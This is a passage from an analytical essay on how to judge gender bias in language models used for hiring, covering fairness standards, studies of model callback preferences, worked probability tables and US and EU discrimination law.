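Whether a model should reproduce a human bias or correct it depends largely on what the model is used for. Qian and colleagues distinguish simulation alignment, which means matching what people actually decide, from outcome alignment, which means reaching a better decision. A researcher simulating people needs simulation alignment, while a firm making decisions needs outcome alignment, so they can reach opposite verdicts on the same model without contradicting each other. Qian and colleagues warn that if the goal is unclear, a model's output may misrepresent social progress. For example, a simulated firm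 that calls back more women than men could give the impression that discrimination against women had ended.

However, the distinction doesn't define what makes a decision better. In the leader elections, a survival test showed who would have led best, but there is no comparable test for two identical CVs. The firm can't use outcome alignment alone to determine whether the right gap is zero or four points in favour of women.

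The firm might also use a simulation to make a decision, for example by asking the model which candidate its managers would like best and then interviewing that person. An accurate answer would carry the managers' preference for men into the shortlist. The standard should therefore depend on how the firm uses the answer as well as how it words the question.

Prompts such as "act as a recruiter" often leave the role unclear. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) sort bias tests into three kinds. Descriptive tests concern the world as it is, normative tests concern the world as it should be, and correlation tests do not specify which. More than half of the 37 sets of fairness tests they reviewed were correlation tests. (This is a different team from the one that ran the hiring experiment with 20 aligned models.)

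One proposal for ambiguous requests in everyday use is to give the user several answers. A Turkish sentence with a gender-neutral pronoun can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor", and a translation program can show both. Similarly, a hiring assistant could report that the managers would probably prefer Tom but that nothing in the CVs separates him from Anna.

This doesn't work when software needs a one-word answer. In that case, there is a reasonable case for treating the request as a real decision. A researcher who gets a poor simulation because the model treats the request as real can reword the prompt, but if the model treats a real decision as a simulation, an applicant may lose an interview and never find out why.

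### Equal treatment

By the standard that Gao and colleagues apply, rejecting Tom because of his name is no more justified than rejecting Anna because of hers. An employer can easily test whether a decision meets this standard by swapping the names and seeing whether the decision changes, without estimating how much discrimination anyone has suffered.

In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, Rozado (2026) calls this view individual fairness. He contrasts it with group fairness, which sometimes allows treating individuals differently to make outcomes more equal between groups. He recommends hiding names and other demographic cues from the model, and monitoring the results for each group because other details can still produce a gap.

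In one of the report's experiments, 20 models chose between a man and a woman in 24 situations. When being chosen was good for the person, as with a promotion or a loan, the models picked the woman 56.4% of the time. When it was bad, as with a layoff or an eviction, they picked the man only 51.3% of the time. A model trying to compensate women for past disadvantages would presumably protect them from layoffs as well as promote them, so the result is some evidence that the models don't follow a consistent corrective principle.

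But the models' preference for whoever came first also mostly disappeared in the unfavourable situations. Another possible explanation is that the documents in those situations differed more in substance, so any slight preference was less likely to affect the choice.

Equal treatment becomes harder to define when groups differ. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in group A are qualified, and 20 of 100 in group B are. A test passes 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people in both groups.

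| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people who pass | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified people who pass | 10 | 16 |
| Share of those who pass who are qualified | 80% | 50% |

The test makes the same kinds of error equally often in both groups, but a pass means less in group B. An employer who wants a pass to mean the same thing for everyone must accept different error rates. Unless the test is perfect, no design can avoid this choice. (Rozado describes the conflict as one between the share of unqualified people who pass and the meaning of a pass. Those two can be equal across groups, but only if the test misses qualified people at different rates.)

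This problem doesn't justify the model's preference for Anna over Tom, though. Their CVs are identical and their groups are equally able, so the different standards of equal treatment all require rating them equally.

### Corrective preference

The model might make the whole job market fairer even if, considered alone, it treats Tom unfairly. Suppose people apply to two firms that decide independently, and each firm calls back either 12% of men and 8% of women, 10% of each, or, like the model, 8% of men and 12% of women.

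| The two firms | A man's chance of at least one callback | A woman's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both favour men | 22.6% | 15.4% |
| One favours men, one treats both equally | 20.8% | 17.2% |
| One favours men, one uses the model | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Both use the model | 15.4% | 22.6% |

If one firm favours men, women are still worse off overall even when the other firm treats everyone equally. The model offsets this disadvantage and makes the chances equal, which is a serious argument for a corrective preference.

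The last row shows that the correction works only while the other firm keeps its old bias. If both firms adopt the model, men end up with the same disadvantage that women had at first. It also isn't safe to assume that other employers favour men, since in Kline and colleagues' audit some firms favoured men and others women. In a field where employers already favour women, the same model would widen the gap.

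Another argument is that if women face more obstacles to promotion, the same job title on a CV may be better evidence of ability in a woman than in a man. This depends on how the obstacles work. Suppose half of all men and half of all women are able. Women might have to meet a higher bar for promotion, or managers might ignore one woman in three regardless of her ability.

| | Men | Women, higher bar | Women, one in three ignored |
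|---|---|---|---|
| Able people who get promoted | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Less able people who get promoted | 10% | 5% | 6.7% |
| Share of promoted people who are able | 75% | 80% | 75% |
| Share of unpromoted people who are able | 44% | 46% | 46% |

If managers hold women to a higher standard for promotion, a promoted woman is likely to be a stronger candidate than a promoted man. If managers instead overlook women at random, promoted women are no stronger on average, and only women who haven't been promoted should be rated slightly higher. Favoring every woman by the same amount fits neither case well. The firm could also avoid guessing from gender by having every candidate do a sample of the actual work.

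The measured preferences also don't correspond to need. Of the groups in Wang and colleagues' hiring experiment, disabled applicants face the most discrimination from employers, yet the aligned models still penalised them on average. A deliberate corrective policy would probably have started with them. And if a preference is a side effect of training, nobody has decided how large it should be, whom it should help or when it should end. Someone can support affirmative action by an accountable institution and still object to a preference that arose this way.

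### Difference awareness

Wang, Phan and colleagues argue that fairness research relies too heavily on identical treatment. They found that 32 of the 37 sets of tests they reviewed rewarded models for ignoring group differences. But some differences matter, such as the US military draft applying only to men. Similarly, a shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap.

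They wrote 16,000 questions, half of which call for treating groups differently and half for treating them alike. Two scores measure the results:

difference awareness = correct distinctions ÷ questions that call for a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + distinctions where the groups should be treated alike)

The second score, contextual awareness, penalises a model that draws distinctions everywhere. Suppose 1,000 questions call for a distinction between groups and 1,000 don't. A model that always favours a group, and picks the right one whenever a distinction is called for, scores 100% on difference awareness but only 50% on contextual awareness (1,000 ÷ 2,000).

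Two models that scored at least 95% on older fairness tests rarely exceeded 75% on either difference awareness or contextual awareness. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Telling models to be unbiased usually lowered difference awareness, even on factual questions. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation would answer, after that instruction, that neither sex was.

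Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. They had ten models decide whether group membership should matter before answering each question. This gave the best difference-awareness score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. Defining the two principles in the prompt helped less. But this score doesn't penalise unnecessary distinctions, so a higher score isn't enough to show better judgement.

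These results don't conflict with the résumé experiments, since a model can give answers that support equal treatment when asked openly about groups and still favour a résumé with a woman's name.

The harder objection is that some of the answers scored as correct depend on contested values. One question asks whether more effort should go into increasing the number of Black management analysts, White management analysts, or neither. The tests count "Black Americans" as correct, but someone who believes in strictly equal treatment would choose neither. Wang, Phan and colleagues accept that people may reject the values behind such questions, and advise users to choose the tests that suit their purpose instead of averaging all of them.

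Accepting the official answer is no reason to prefer Anna to Tom. A greater effort to recruit women could mean advertising the job more widely, which doesn't require rejecting anyone because of his name. Difference awareness would matter if Anna used a wheelchair and needed an accessible interview room. For two identical CVs and an ordinary office job, it leads to the same decision as equal treatment.

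### Three causes of the same gap

The callback rates alone don't show why the model prefers women. Economists who study discrimination distinguish three causes, and each could produce the same four-point gap.

- **Accurate inference:** women with these CVs really do perform better in this job, and the model uses gender to predict performance. (This drops the assumption of equal ability.)
- **Inaccurate inference:** men and women perform equally well, but the model predicts that women will do better.
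- **Plain preference:** the model favours women whatever it predicts about their performance. Its training might simply have rewarded choosing them.

Correct information should reduce a bias caused by a mistaken prediction but not one caused by a plain preference, so the two need different remedies. An employer could look for three kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Accurate inference | Inaccurate inference | Plain preference |
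|---|---|---|---|
| Do women with these CVs perform better? | Yes | No | Not necessarily |
| Does the gap shrink when both applicants have the same result on a reliable work test? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the gap shrink when the model receives correct figures for each group's performance? | No | Yes | No |

Each test can mislead. Managers' performance ratings may be biased. Comparing the average man and woman after hiring can also give the wrong answer, because a few outstanding men can raise the men's average even if the weakest man hired was weaker than the weakest woman hired. The useful comparison is between men and women who were only just good enough to be hired.

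Adding a work test can also shrink the gap without removing a plain preference. If both applicants do very well, the model may call both back nearly every time, which would mostly hide the preference. An employer can reduce this problem by choosing a middling test result, so that the decision stays close. A model may also ignore the figures it receives, in which case an inaccurate inference would look like a plain preference.

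Researchers have found one clear case of inaccurate inference in the hiring game with invented groups, where any belief that the Tufa made worse doctors had to be false. Preferences about real groups are harder to classify. In Wang and colleagues' hiring experiment, part of the advantage for women depended on the employment history in the résumé, but the rest could be a plain preference or a general belief about women.

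### The law

In the United States, an accurate inference does not justify treating applicants differently by sex, and men have the same protection as women. In June 2025, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*. A lower court had required extra evidence from her because she belonged to a majority group. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement and sent the case back without deciding whether her employer had discriminated. The Congressional Research Service concludes that discrimination law protects minority and majority groups equally, so Tom would face the same standard of proof as Anna.

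A corrective motive does not by itself make a demographic preference in hiring lawful. In March 2025 the US Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, warned that the ban on using race or sex in employment also covers diversity programmes. The National Law Review quotes the commission's position that "there is no such thing as 'reverse' discrimination; there is only discrimination". US law has some exceptions for remedying past discrimination, as Wang, Phan and colleagues note, but an employer would struggle to defend a model's unplanned preference as such a remedy.

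US law also restricts practices that treat everyone alike but disadvantage one group, an effect lawyers call disparate impact. A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, also titled *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), argues that the ruling reaffirmed both the disparate impact doctrine and a colour-blind view of equal protection, and that a conflict between the two is approaching. An employer may have to watch for a gap between groups, but closing it by adding points for women could itself be discrimination.

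The best-known US case about automated hiring is against Workday, which supplies hiring software. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. The ruling did not establish that the software discriminated. The case matters to suppliers of language models because the defendant is the software company, not an employer.

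New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires automated hiring tools to undergo bias audits, which compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. In the invented case, the managers called back women at 67% of the men's rate, and the model calls back men at 67% of the women's rate, so an audit would show equal disparities in opposite directions. But as with the pymetrics data, a gap among real applicants could also come from other differences between the groups.

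The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk, so they need a formal assessment and continuing monitoring. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest.
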